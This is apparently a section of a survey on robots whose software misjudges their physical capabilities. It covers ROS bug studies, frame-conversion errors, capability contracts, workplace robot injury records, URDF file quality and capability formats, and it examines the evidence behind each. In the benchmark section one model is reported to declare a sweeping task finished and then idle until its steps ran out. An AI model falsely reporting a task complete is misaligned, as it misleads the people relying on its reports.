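Other dangerous bugs were unrelated to the robot's limits. A rounding error sometimes sent a robot in the opposite direction. One program ignored the shutdown signal, so the operator could not use that signal to stop a robot that was behaving dangerously. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user's cancel request crashed the control module and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle. Bugs that keep a robot from stopping also weaken the checkers described earlier, because many of them rely on being able to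 stop the robot.

The 9% figure is a poor estimate of how often mismatch causes failures in general. Timperley and colleagues chose the seven systems deliberately and warn against applying their percentages to other robots. The "models" label includes some faults that only affected a display, and bugs under other labels may involve errors about the robot's body. The researchers also relabelled a sample of 30 bugs and found a missing or incorrect label on six.

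The bugs' effects are also uncertain. Timperley and colleagues labeled 44 bugs as making the robot behave incorrectly and 106 as having no meaningful effect on the robot as a whole, but they had to make educated guesses because many reports did not describe what the robot had been doing. They did not count injuries.

The bugs were often easier to fix than to find. Half of the fixes changed about a dozen lines or fewer. Of the 156 fixed bugs that caused failures while the software was starting or running, only 15 had fixes that included an automatic test, so developers relied largely on someone noticing the robot misbehave.

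Newer collections are larger or easier to use for testing repairs. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) collects 885 bugs, and *Robo-SWE* (2026) turns reported problems from 28 code repositories into repair tasks for AI. *Robo-SWE* cautions that passing its software tests does not guarantee that a robot will behave correctly.

### How a frame error sends an arm to the wrong place

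A position such as "1 metre forward" only has meaning relative to a coordinate frame, which consists of an origin and three directions. A robot usually has a frame for its base, one for each camera and one for each moving part, and a simple commercial robot can have as many as 81. Whenever one module passes a position to another that uses a different frame, software has to convert the coordinates.

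*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens when nobody checks a plan against what the robot can do. In the usual ROS convention, the first coordinate points forward, the second left and the third up.

1. One module locates an object 1 metre in front of the robot's base and publishes its position as (1, 0, 0).
2. The camera sits 0.5 m in front of the base's origin and 0.2 m to the left, and it faces left. Seen from the camera, the object is 0.2 m behind and 0.5 m to the right, so the correct position in the camera's frame is (−0.2, −0.5, 0).
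3. The module that moves the arm expects positions in the camera's frame. It receives (1, 0, 0) without conversion and takes this to mean 1 metre in front of the camera.
4. The arm reaches for a point 0.5 m in front of the base and 1.2 m to its left. That is 1.3 m from the object.

Each module handles the message correctly by its own conventions, and the description of the arm may be perfect. A reach check might stop this movement, because the false target is also 1.3 m from the base and many arms are shorter than that. With a smaller offset, the false target would probably be within reach and pass the check.

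*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) checks source code for coordinate frame errors without running the robot. It uses ROS naming rules and the operations in the code to work out which frame each variable belongs to, then reports inconsistent combinations. In one project, it found a conversion from a camera's frame to a map's frame that changed the directions of the axes but didn't change them back.

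The program reported 190 inconsistencies in 180 public projects, and Kate and colleagues judged 154 of them to be real. Only eight of the 154 were incorrect conversions. In 100, the developer had left out a frame's label, and in another 29 a variable's name gave the conversion backwards. A missing label may do no harm until another developer reuses the code and guesses the wrong frame.

Kate and colleagues reported 52 of the problems to projects that were still active and received 18 replies. In 15 cases, the developers acknowledged or fixed the problem. In the other three, they declined to act, either because the project had ended or because they did not expect anyone else to use the code.

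PhysFrame can detect a conversion that turns the axes the wrong way, but it has no measurements of the physical robot. If a file puts a camera 50 cm from the base when the true distance is 52 cm, PhysFrame can't detect the error because nothing in the code is inconsistent.

### Contracts between modules

PhysFrame checks one kind of assumption. Qin and colleagues wanted to check many at once, before the robot runs, so they designed a capability contract, which is a machine-checkable statement of what a software module needs, guarantees and may do. Each contract has six parts, which they call dimensions. For a grasping module, the contract might include the following:

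- Signature: the module takes the object's position in metres, measured from the robot's base.
- Behaviour: the gripper must be open at the start and will be holding the object at the end.
- Resources: the module needs a wrist camera and exclusive control of the gripper.
- Permissions: it may work within half a metre of a person.
- Recovery: if the object slips, it tries again up to three times and then asks for help.
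- Version: it works with version 3.0 or later of the arm's driver.

A checker program compares the contracts of two modules and reports any conflict. Qin and colleagues tested whether it would have predicted failures that other people had already documented. They reconstructed each module's contract from its published interface and ran the checker on the contracts. Before the test, they froze the checker's code and recorded a digital fingerprint of it so that they could not adjust the rules to fit a particular bug. A prediction counted only if the checker also identified the correct dimension.

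One set of failures came from ROBUST, a collection of 221 bugs. The researchers considered 92 of them relevant to how modules fit together, but most of those turned out to be installation, logic or firmware faults. After the researchers excluded these and others, 32 remained. The other set was 16 bugs from ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, mostly taken from public issue trackers and developer forums.

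| Method | ROBUST | ROS 2 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full contracts | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 16 (62%) |
| Message types only | 2 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Message types and delivery settings | 2 of 32 | 3 of 16 |
| Version numbers only | 0 of 32 | 3 of 16 |

No simpler method predicted more than 19% of either set. The full checker's advantage over the best of them is statistically significant on both sets, but it includes the simpler checks and so could hardly have done worse. The choice of denominator matters more than this advantage, because ten bugs are 31% of the 32 that Qin and colleagues scored but less than 5% of all the bugs in ROBUST. Contracts of this kind would therefore have left most of the bugs in ROBUST in place.

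### Which dimensions made the difference

The next table splits the results by dimension. Some bugs belong to more than one, so the columns add up to more than 32 and 16.

| Dimension | ROBUST | ROS 2 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 4 of 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Resources | no cases | 2 of 4 |
| Permissions | no cases | no cases |
| Recovery | no cases | 0 of 2 |
| Version | 6 of 18 | 5 of 7 |

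Version produced 11 of the 20 correct predictions. Typically, a module still listens for a topic, setting or command that a new release of another module has renamed or removed.

Resources predicted only two failures, but none of the simpler methods predicted either. In both failures, two modules tried to control the same motors. Qin and colleagues reproduced this conflict with a simulated wheeled robot. When one module sent speed commands, the robot advanced between 37 and 77 cm in four seconds. When a second module also sent commands, the robot advanced 2 to 8 cm and turned off course.

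The other dimensions added less. The three behaviour predictions concerned delivery settings, which ROS 2 already checks when two nodes connect. Recovery failures tend to appear only while a robot is running, so comparing files in advance did not reveal them. Nobody had documented a suitable permission failure, so Qin and colleagues justify that dimension with safety standards and access controls.

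The ROBUST bugs that the checker missed are more informative about capability mismatch than the ones it caught. Two of the missed bugs were errors in how the software described Motoman arms, one in a joint's specification and the other in the joint limits. Qin and colleagues consider joint ranges outside the scope of their contracts, which describe a module's interface and not the arm. Adding joint ranges to the contracts might not have helped, because a developer would probably have copied them from the same incorrect file.

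The 20 predictions are therefore evidence that modules often make incompatible assumptions about each other, and that a program can find some of these conflicts in advance. They provide almost no evidence about reach, load or grip.

### False alarms and knowledge of the answer

To test for false alarms, Qin and colleagues made a corrected copy of each of the 16 ROS 2 cases by removing the documented conflict. The checker accepted all 16, but this test was easy because they had removed exactly what the checker looks for. They also tested the real repaired versions of six bugs. The checker accepted five and wrongly flagged the sixth, because the repaired module used a command with the same name as before and the checker could not detect that the developers had adapted the code.

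A more serious concern is that the researchers knew about each failure when they reconstructed the contracts, so they might have included details that gave the conflict away. To test this, they gave independent annotators 15 descriptions of module pairs with all mention of the bugs removed. The annotators found all six of the signature, resource and delivery conflicts and correctly cleared the pairs without conflicts.

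Qin and colleagues did not reproduce a set of version predictions that came from one unreliable rule, and they removed the rule. The change lowered their score, but it means the final checker is not quite the one they froze at the start.

As a further check, an AI agent that had not been told about the bugs rebuilt the relevant contract entries from public files for every successful prediction. It confirmed 20 of them. This also led the researchers to withdraw two of the ROS 2 predictions, which reduced the result on that set from 71% to 62%. Qin and colleagues say the strongest remaining test is for a second team to reconstruct all the contracts independently.

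### Twenty-four minutes for one contract

Contracts are useful only if developers write them. In a test by Qin and colleagues, a co-author who had not helped design the checker wrote a contract for a precision-grasping module in 24 minutes, spending three to five minutes on each dimension. The co-author had to estimate how much computing power the module would need, and found it hard to decide whether some limits belonged under resources or permissions.

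The researchers present this as a single illustration and do not generalise from it. The person who wrote the contract was a member of the project and had a worked example to follow, so an outside developer might well take longer. The 24 minutes also cover only writing the contract, not testing whether it is accurate, and the checker assumes that every contract is. For example, the contract limits the force to 15 newtons, but nobody tested during the session whether a gripper could keep to that limit.

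### Deaths and injuries at work

Accident records cover injuries, which bug records rarely do, but they contain far less about the software. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, according to the descriptions, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

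The Bureau codes each death by the object that caused it and by the type of event, such as "caught in running equipment or machinery". The object codes have no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read each match. The total depends heavily on such choices. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, covered two more years, but the later count is missing at least 20 of those 61 deaths.

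Two other studies looked mainly at injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

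The largest set comes from Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They identified 1,076 claims, about 85% of which involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. About 58% came from contact with objects or equipment. Another 21% came from overexertion and similar strains, which can occur even when the robot is working correctly, such as when a worker hurts their back loading parts for it.

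A program assigned the event codes from descriptions of one to three sentences. Reviewers then recorded whether the robot was fixed or mobile, autonomous or working with people, caged or uncaged, and powered on or off. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. The reviewers coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered.

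### Looking for a wrong assumption in the file

Those four labels don't show why the wheel moved. The vehicle's software may have failed to detect the worker, or the vehicle may have rolled because its brake was weaker than the software assumed. Only the second would be a capability mismatch. None of the codes in Layne's study or the Ohio study records what the software assumed about the robot, and descriptions of one to three sentences are unlikely to include it.

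Full investigations are more informative. Layne summarises one in which an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In another, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. As far as these summaries show, both machines made movements well within their abilities, so a better description of their reach or payload would not have prevented either accident. The danger was that the machines could still start with a person in the way, and the usual remedy is to shut off the power and lock it out before anyone goes near.

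But we can learn little from these cases about robots with AI planners. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which generally repeat a programmed movement. If the arm can't reach or lift a part, engineers will usually find out during installation. An AI planner chooses new steps for each request, so it can plan a lift that nobody has tried on that machine. The fatality records end in 2017 and the Ohio claims in 2020, before language models began to plan robots' tasks. Even if capability mismatch caused few deaths in those years, that would be weak evidence that such deaths will stay rare.

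The records also miss cases, probably not at random. An overloaded arm that stops with an error injures nobody and leaves no claim. If the arm drops a box on somebody's foot, a short description may mention only the falling box, so a search for "robot" would miss the claim. The Ohio system insures about two-thirds of the state's workers, and some employers insure themselves instead. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that injuries from newer kinds of robot are poorly documented.

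Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. This does not show how the risk from each robot changed, because Suresh and colleagues did not count the robots or the hours that people spent near them.

The opposite problem is that hindsight can make almost any accident look like a capability mismatch. Once investigators know that a worker was on top of the machine, they can say that the robot could complete a cycle safely only with nobody there, and that its software lacked this precondition. The earlier test of whether a different robot would remove the hazard helps here, because a stronger arm would have been just as dangerous to that worker.

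An investigator could explain an accident much better if a robot with an AI planner logged its plan, the capability description it was using, each checker's verdict, the commands it sent and the forces it measured. In the earlier example, where an arm with a "10 kg payload" held an 8 kg box at full stretch, the log would show that the description set no limit on how far out the arm could hold a load, and that the shoulder was overloaded. The investigator could then correct the description and replay the plan in a simulator to see whether a checker would have stopped the lift.

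Accident logs alone would still make errors in the description seem more important than they are. The same incomplete payload figure might appear in the logs of thousands of harmless lifts, so investigators would also need a sample of uneventful runs to see whether these errors are more common before accidents.

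## Describing capabilities across different robots

The payload figure in that example left out one condition for one arm. A planner that serves many robots depends on a separate description of each. One checker can use all these descriptions only if they give the same kind of information in the same form.

For each skill, the checker needs its name and parameters, its preconditions and effects, and its physical limits. Each limit needs a unit, a reference point and the conditions under which it holds, such as "4 kg, with the load no more than 0.5 m from the shoulder". The checker also needs a source for the value it compares with the limit, since a weight limit is useless if nothing on the robot can estimate weight. The description must distinguish "no limit" from "not measured", because a checker that treats a blank field as "no limit" will approve plans that exceed any limit the author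 forgot to enter.

### One skill name, two arms

Suppose a warehouse has two robot arms of the same model. One has a two-finger gripper and the other has a suction cup 40 mm across, and both have a skill called "pick". A short description of each might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | Two-finger gripper | Suction cup |
|---|---|---|
| Call | pick(object) | pick(object) |
| Preconditions | Fingers open and empty | Cup empty, pump running |
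| Suitable objects | Some part is 10 to 80 mm thick | Has a flat, smooth, airtight patch at least 50 mm across |
| Free space needed | Two opposite sides | One face |
| Heaviest object within 0.5 m | 4 kg | 3 kg held from above, 1.5 kg held from the side |
| Evidence of a grasp | Fingers stop before they close fully | Pressure in the cup is at least 50 kPa below the air outside |
| Effect | Robot is holding the object | Robot is holding the object |
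| If the power fails | Fingers stay shut | Object falls |

The suction limits are based on the holding force, which is the pressure difference times the area of the cup. A difference of 50 kPa over 0.00126 m² gives about 63 newtons. Halving that for safety leaves enough force to hold about 3.2 kg from above. If the cup holds a box by its side, only friction stops the box from sliding down, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5 the limit drops to about 1.6 kg.

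Rough cardboard leaks air, so the pressure difference might reach only 20 kPa, which gives about 25 newtons of holding force. A 2.5 kg box weighs 24.5 newtons, so the cup could just about hold it still but would drop it as soon as the arm accelerated upwards. A checker that tests only the 3 kg limit would pass this lift, while one that also tests the pressure would stop the arm before the box left the table.

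A planner that is given only "pick(object)" will treat the two arms as interchangeable. But the suction cup can lift a book lying flat between other books, where fingers have no room, and the fingers can lift a mesh bag, which no suction cup can seal against.

The shared effect is also misleading. Both skills end with the robot holding the object, so both satisfy the precondition of a step such as "carry the box over the walkway", but a power cut during that step would be dangerous with only one of the arms. The gripper's fingers also cover two sides of the box, so it may not be able to slide the box into a tight slot that the suction arm could fill easily. If the description recorded how the robot is holding the object, the checker could treat these cases differently.

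Shared names are still useful because the planner doesn't have to learn every robot's commands. *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives humanoids, wheeled bases and arms a common set of calls such as "pick(object=mug)", each with preconditions and expected effects. Software written for each body carries out the call and reports problems such as a failed grasp, an unreachable pose or a risk of collision, so the planner can try something else. This is a reasonable way to discover a robot's limits when a failed attempt does no harm, but not when it could injure someone, as when a suction cup drops a box on a person's foot.

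### What a URDF file contains

The most widely used format for describing a robot's body is the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which the developers of ROS introduced in 2009. A URDF file is a text file that lists the robot's rigid parts, called links, and the joints that connect them. A link can have a mass, a centre of mass, a shape for display and a simpler shape for collision checks. A joint has a type, such as turning or sliding, and an axis. Most moving joints also have limits on position, speed and force or torque.

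Software can use an accurate file to run the reach, collision and torque checks described earlier. But the file doesn't list the robot's skills, their preconditions and effects, or its rated payload. The suction cup in the example would appear as a small cylinder on the end of the arm, indistinguishable from a probe or a pen.

The format is also limited to rigid parts, so it cannot model the soft lip that seals a suction cup. It cannot specify acceleration limits or describe mechanisms whose links form a closed loop, such as the delta robots that sort food on conveyor belts.

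Some omissions make a check too lenient. If a link has a display shape but no collision shape, it looks normal on screen, but a collision checker has nothing to test. Tola and Corke (2023), in *Understanding URDF*, found that many published files include display shapes but not all include collision shapes.

### Errors and disagreements in published files

Tola and Corke collected 322 URDF files from six kinds of source, including robot manufacturers, the ROS-Industrial project and the commercial software MATLAB. The files describe 195 different robots. A few are test files, and one describes the fictional robot R2-D2.

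The official ROS parser, the program that reads a URDF file and builds a model from it, rejected 11 of the 322 files. MATLAB's parser loaded 309, PyBullet's 252 and one Python library's only 7. A robot description that works in one program may fail in another. That failure is fairly safe, since the developer sees an error.

Differences between files that load correctly are more worrying. Sixty robots appeared in more than one source, and for 11 of them the files gave different results for forward kinematics, the calculation of the arm's position from its joint angles. A reach check might therefore pass a target with one file and reject it with the other.

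Some of these 11 robots may have files that disagree but are all accurate, because some files include an extra part for a tool or for the robot's surroundings and so end at a different point on the arm. Tola and Corke compared the files with each other and not with physical robots, so their study shows how often descriptions disagree but not how often they are wrong. But an undocumented difference in the reference point can be as harmful to a checker as an error.

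It is also hard to tell which file to trust. Only 16 of the 30 manufacturers that Tola and Corke examined supplied a URDF file for at least one of their robots, including 8 of the 20 makers of industrial robots. The word "author" appeared in only 13 files. Some robots had several variants for different uses, often with nothing explaining which to choose.

*Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024), which analyses the same files, also reports that the official validation tool accepted a file without any joints and gave no warning, although the documentation required them. Like PhysFrame, the tool can't detect a wrong measurement.

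Tola and Corke (2023) gathered 510 responses from robot developers in December 2022 for a survey also called *Understanding URDF*. Of the 439 who answered a question about how hard it is to create or change a URDF file, 32% rated it difficult, 57% medium and 7% easy.

Respondents most often named placing parts and their shapes as the most painful problem, followed by the lack of tools for finding errors. Some also had trouble matching masses, joint limits and similar values to the real robot. About 65% wanted better validation tools, and 35% wanted numbered versions of the format, because developers can't easily tell which features a given simulator supports.

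Tola and Corke acknowledge that the word "painful" in their question was leading, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey is four years old, and tools may have improved since. But the survey gives a plausible reason for the disagreements between files. Most respondents had written at least one file by hand, and checking a change meant reloading the model into a separate program and looking at it.

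### From parts to capabilities

Several formats describe what a robot can do as well as what parts it has. The Semantic Robot Description Language (SRDL), from 2011, is an early example. It is part of KnowRob, a software system that stores knowledge for robots. According to KnowRob's documentation, SRDL can import a hardware description from a URDF file and label groups of links, for example as "left arm" or "right gripper". It then compares what an action needs with what the robot has, and identifies any missing component or capability.

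Listing a camera and a gripper as requirements for "pick" rules out a robot that has no gripper, but not one whose gripper is too small for the box.

Factories have a similar problem, because they buy machines from many suppliers and want to assign jobs to them without writing new software for each machine. *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues, 2022) presents common definitions from a working group of Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German initiative for digital manufacturing. In this model, a capability describes a function, such as drilling a hole, independently of how a machine performs it. A skill is the program that performs the function on a particular machine, and a service is a capability offered to a customer, with commercial terms such as price.

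Separating capabilities from skills suits the two arms in the warehouse, because both can offer the capability "pick" while using different skills to perform it. But the capability's description must still include each arm's limits. Otherwise, the name "pick" will be misleading at the capability level, as it was at the skill level.

*From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) turns such descriptions into PDDL files that a planner or validator can use directly. The system reads the descriptions from an Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital record of a piece of factory equipment. Each capability has inputs, outputs and parameters, and labels distinguish requirements, assurances and actual values. For the suction arm, "the cup is empty" would be a requirement, "the object is held" an assurance, and a pressure reading an actual value. A checker needs these labels because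 "3 kg" could otherwise mean either the maximum permitted weight or the weight of the box in front of the robot.

The conversion leaves out details of how each skill works, because a symbolic planner needs only preconditions and effects. The paper also singles out two comparisons, "equal" and "not equal". These can express a condition such as "the hand is empty", but a load limit that changes with distance requires arithmetic.

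A more recent format covers permission and recovery. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability package with eight fields: name, interface, preconditions, postconditions, permissions, risk, rollback and environment. The rollback field records whether and how the robot can undo the action. The environment field records whether the robot may use the capability only in simulation, on real hardware, or only with a person's approval. Like the capability contracts described earlier, the package can therefore include rules unrelated to physical limits such as the arm's strength.

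Reach, load and grip have no fields of their own, so they would have to go under preconditions, and whoever writes them decides whether to put "object is liftable" or a torque limit. Qin and colleagues tested the system that uses these packages only in simulation, where it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It also detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, but the researchers had set the simulated detectors to an average sensitivity of 60%, so that figure mostly reflects the setting they chose. The results are evidence that the software follows its rules, but they don't show whether people can fill in the eight fields correctly for a physical robot.

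### Deriving a description from the URDF file

If writing descriptions is the bottleneck, software could derive part of them from existing files. EMOS, a system from Chen and colleagues, generates its robot resumes from URDF files. A language model writes the summary from a shortened file that keeps the link and joint names, and it can infer how the robot moves from names such as "wheel" and "leg". A program calculates the numbers for reach by sampling many arm positions.

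How much each part contributed depended on the task. Without the numbers, success at rearranging objects on one floor fell from 28.35% to 9.20%, while success at navigation and perception fell much less. When the researchers also replaced the written summary with a role description written by a person, navigation success fell from 37.37% to 14.14%. Text apparently gave enough information to keep a wheeled robot off the stairs, but not enough to determine which arm could reach the back of a bed.

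The shortening removes the masses of the links along with their shapes, so the model can't take weight into account when it writes the summary. The numerical part for the arm covers the region it can reach but not how much it can lift. This made no difference in a simulator where objects snap to the gripper, but it would if the arm had to lift a 15 kg box.

Even correct numbers can lead to a wrong verdict. In EMOS, the language model writes a small program to check whether an object is within reach. The program should combine the horizontal distance and the height difference, but Chen and colleagues found cases where it used only the height. Suppose an arm can reach 1 m, and an object is 0.9 m away horizontally and 0.6 m higher than the arm's centre. The true distance is

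√(0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.08 m

so the object is out of reach. The faulty program compares 0.6 m with 1 m and passes it. In other cases, the model invented a third coordinate. This mistake has a simple remedy, which is to have engineers write the reach check once and let the language model call it.

### Formal records and plain language

The main argument for a formal description is that a program can enforce it, and the main objection is the work needed to write it. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), who have built such models themselves, describe formal modelling in manufacturing as labour-intensive and error-prone, and say that it takes deep expertise. *Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (2022), a survey of a decade of conference papers, lists differing levels of abstraction among the problems to solve before practical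 use. One engineer might record "assemble the pump" as a single capability, while another might divide it into twenty.

A formal capability may also describe a skill's behaviour in too little detail. In *Capability-Driven Skill Generation with LLMs*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues (2025) tried to have a language model write a skill's code from its formal capability. They usually had to add a description in ordinary language of what the skill should do. The capability alone was enough only in very simple cases, such as reporting the robot's position. Two skills can therefore match the same formal capability but make a robot move quite differently near a person.

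The alternative is to describe the machine to the planner in plain language. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced, lets a language model discover and call outside functions. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff used it to connect Claude Sonnet 4 to three functions in a laboratory factory: one looked up the spindle speed for a drill, one ran the drill, and one sent a mobile robot to move workpieces. Comments in the code gave each function's purpose, units and limits, and there was no formal capability model.

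They tried four scenarios, and the model completed all of them:

- It looked up the speed, drilled the part and had the robot take it to the assembly station.
- When a user asked for a drill diameter that wasn't in the lookup table, the function returned an error and the model asked for a different diameter.
- When the workpiece was at another station, the model had the robot fetch it first.
- When a user wrote "stainless steel" and the table had only "stainless", the model retried with the shorter name.

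Four successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 53%, and Vieira da Silva and colleagues say that reliability remains an open question. The scenarios are more useful for showing where the safety came from. In the second, the lookup function rejected the diameter, so code enforced the limit and the model only had to respond sensibly. In the fourth, the model's flexibility helped, but it could also lead the model to substitute a different alloy with a similar name, and the drill might then run at the wrong speed.

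In their design, a limit that concerns one function, such as a maximum drill diameter of 50 mm, can be a test inside that function, and the test works whether or not the model has read the comment. A rule that connects functions, such as "use this only after clamping the part", exists only as text because no single function can check it, so nothing forces the planner to follow it. A precondition checker handles rules about order well, so giving up the formal model does the most harm here.

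The earlier question tests showed that even the best planners sometimes break a limit stated in the prompt, so stating the limit there is not, by itself, a reliable safeguard for a 15 kg load.

Most of the work can serve both approaches. An engineer could record the limits once in a structured form for the checker, and software could generate the planner's text from that record to keep the two consistent. A language model could draft the record too, since Vieira da Silva and colleagues have also used one to generate capability models from written task descriptions. Expensive measurements would still be needed, because no model can work out from a manual how well a certain suction cup seals against a certain supplier's cardboard.

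### What manufacturers have to state

Manufacturers already measure some of these limits because safety rules require it. ISO 10218-1:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots as they leave the manufacturer, requires information for users that includes the robot's load capacity, reach, and stopping time and distance. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, requires designers to determine a machine's limits, including its intended use, range of movement and the service life of its parts, and to inform users about any remaining risks.

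Stopping data would be very useful to a checker. If a gripper moves at 1 m/s and slows evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, it travels another 15 cm. A plan that leaves 10 cm between the gripper and a person's hand is unsafe even if the robot reacts instantly. Stopping distance grows with speed and usually with load, so a single stopping distance would have the same weakness as a single payload figure.

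Software generally can't read this information in the form manufacturers supply. The standards specify what a manufacturer must tell people, and a manual with tables and diagrams meets that requirement. The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery allows digital instructions, but these can be PDFs, and a planner can't reliably extract a limit and all its conditions from a chart in a PDF. URDF has no standard field for rated payload or stopping distance. An Asset Administration Shell could hold both if manufacturers agreed on names and units.

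Even a perfect file from the arm's manufacturer would not describe "pick", because the manufacturer doesn't know which tool the arm will carry. The rated load normally includes the tool, so an arm rated for 5 kg with a 1.2 kg gripper can lift at most 3.8 kg. The gripper's maker knows its grip force, the programmer knows how fast the skill moves the arm, and the integrator, who assembles the installation, knows where people walk. Somebody has to combine these facts, and under ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for complete robot installations, the integrator is mainly responsible for the safety of the whole installation. It is much less clear who would combine them for a home robot that downloads a new skill.

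### One planner, several bodies

Description formats matter partly because models do not handle every robot equally well from a short description. RobotWorld, a simulated benchmark that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran in September and October 2026, gives the broadest view so far of how the same model performs with different robots. For each of its 84 tasks, drawn from 20 earlier projects, the model received documentation of the robot's commands, including units, coordinate frames and bounds. The simulation paused while the model was computing its response, which removed one difficulty of controlling real robots.

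| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Solved by any of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms and hands | 38 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Arms on mobile bases | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Legged movement and balance | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flying | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 84 | 16 | 13 | 21 |

Of the other three models, Kimi K3 completed two tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one each. So documenting the commands was not enough for reliable control of any of these robots.

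The table is weak evidence that one body is harder than another, because the tasks differ along with the robots. Yang and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not isolate the effect of the body. Opus 5.5 did best at flying, but there were only four flying tasks, each attempted once. Even the difference between its 7 of 38 with fixed arms and 0 of 20 with mobile ones could be chance.

Most of the failures that Yang and colleagues describe in detail don't come from ignorance of the robot's limits. Kimi K3 knocked over a bottle it was supposed to pour from and ran out of steps before it could recover. In a sweeping task, it declared the job finished and spent its last 69 calls moving an empty arm up and down. DeepSeek wrongly concluded that it had reached a stove and sent a speed of zero until time ran out. In one case that did involve a limit, Astra learned of it when the motion software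 rejected a command to turn the wrist camera on an idle arm. Astra then lowered the arm, moved it closer and tried again, and the camera turned.

Most other benchmarks cover a narrower range of bodies. Yang and colleagues compared RobotWorld with six others, of which five included navigation but none reported tasks on balance, driving or flight. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives a reason to expect results from one body to carry over only partly. A strategy such as searching the drawer before the cabinet may suit many robots, provided the new one can open both, but skills depend on the actions and observations a particular body provides.

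The benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for EMOS covers fewer kinds of movement but tests the match between task and body more directly. For tasks that involved perception or rearranging objects on one floor, they ran a fixed plan twice, swapping the robots' jobs between runs. In one run, for example, the Fetch robot, which can reach higher, moved the first object, and the Stretch robot, which can reach further sideways, moved the second. The researchers kept an episode only if exactly one of the two runs succeeded, so a planner that ignored the difference between the robots could not do well consistently.

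The same method could test whether a model uses a robot's description. In a simulator where objects can fall, researchers could have the model control the suction arm using the gripper's description, then repeat the tasks with the correct description. If the model did equally well both times, it would not be using the description, and a better format would not help. If it dropped more boxes with the wrong description, the difference would measure how many drops an accurate description prevents.

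## Keeping the description true as the robot changes

An accurate description can become wrong within six months as rubber wears and people swap tools or install new software. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, says that a robot's body can change without any explicit signal to its software, because of worn motors, loose joints, drifting sensors or even a replaced hand.

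### What goes out of date

- Wear. If a worn lip halves the friction between the warehouse suction cup and a box held from the side, the safe limit falls to about 0.8 kg, but the description still says 1.5 kg. (These figures are invented.)
- Damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, removed a leg from a six-legged robot, and its usual gait slowed from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04.
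- A changed tool. Replacing a 1.2 kg gripper with a 2 kg one lowers the weight an arm can lift by 0.8 kg.
- Lost calibration. If the angle sensor in the shoulder is off by 1°, the tip of an arm stretched out to 0.9 m is about 1.6 cm from where the software places it.
- A low battery. Conner and colleagues name this as a reason for a movement to fail, along with a camera failure that leaves the robot unable to see. They give these as examples and do not measure them.
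- A software update. The DynaHarness update that made the robot worse at stove tasks changed nothing about the arm. Renamed commands cause similar trouble between ROS modules.

A battery drains every day, so the description can include a precondition such as a minimum charge. People know when they install an update or change a tool, so they can check the result before the robot goes back to work. Wear and damage come without warning. A runtime monitor like ModelPlex can show that the robot no longer matches its model, but may not show which part of the model is wrong.

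### Checking a new version of a skill

A new version of a skill can be better at its task and still make the robot less safe. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grasping skill whose new version grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. The new version succeeds more often, and every grasp stays below the force limit, so a checker that looks at one action at a time passes every grasp. But the rate of abnormal events rises from 5% to 18%, and the robot's procedure for recovering from a failed grasp relied on the alignment check.

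Their system therefore compares each new version with the old one before the robot may use it. It makes four checks:

- Interface: can the existing planner still call the skill, with the same parameters, preconditions and effects?
- Policy: do the robot's rules cover everything the new version may do, and does it need new permissions?
- Behaviour: how do its success rate, speed, retries, rule violations and abnormal events compare with the old version's?
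- Recovery: if the new version fails, can the robot still stop safely or go back to the old one?

After a version passes, it runs in an isolated simulation with added disturbances. Next it runs in "shadow" mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but does not control the robot. It takes over only after both stages, and a monitor can restore the old version, which is called rollback, if performance or safety gets worse.

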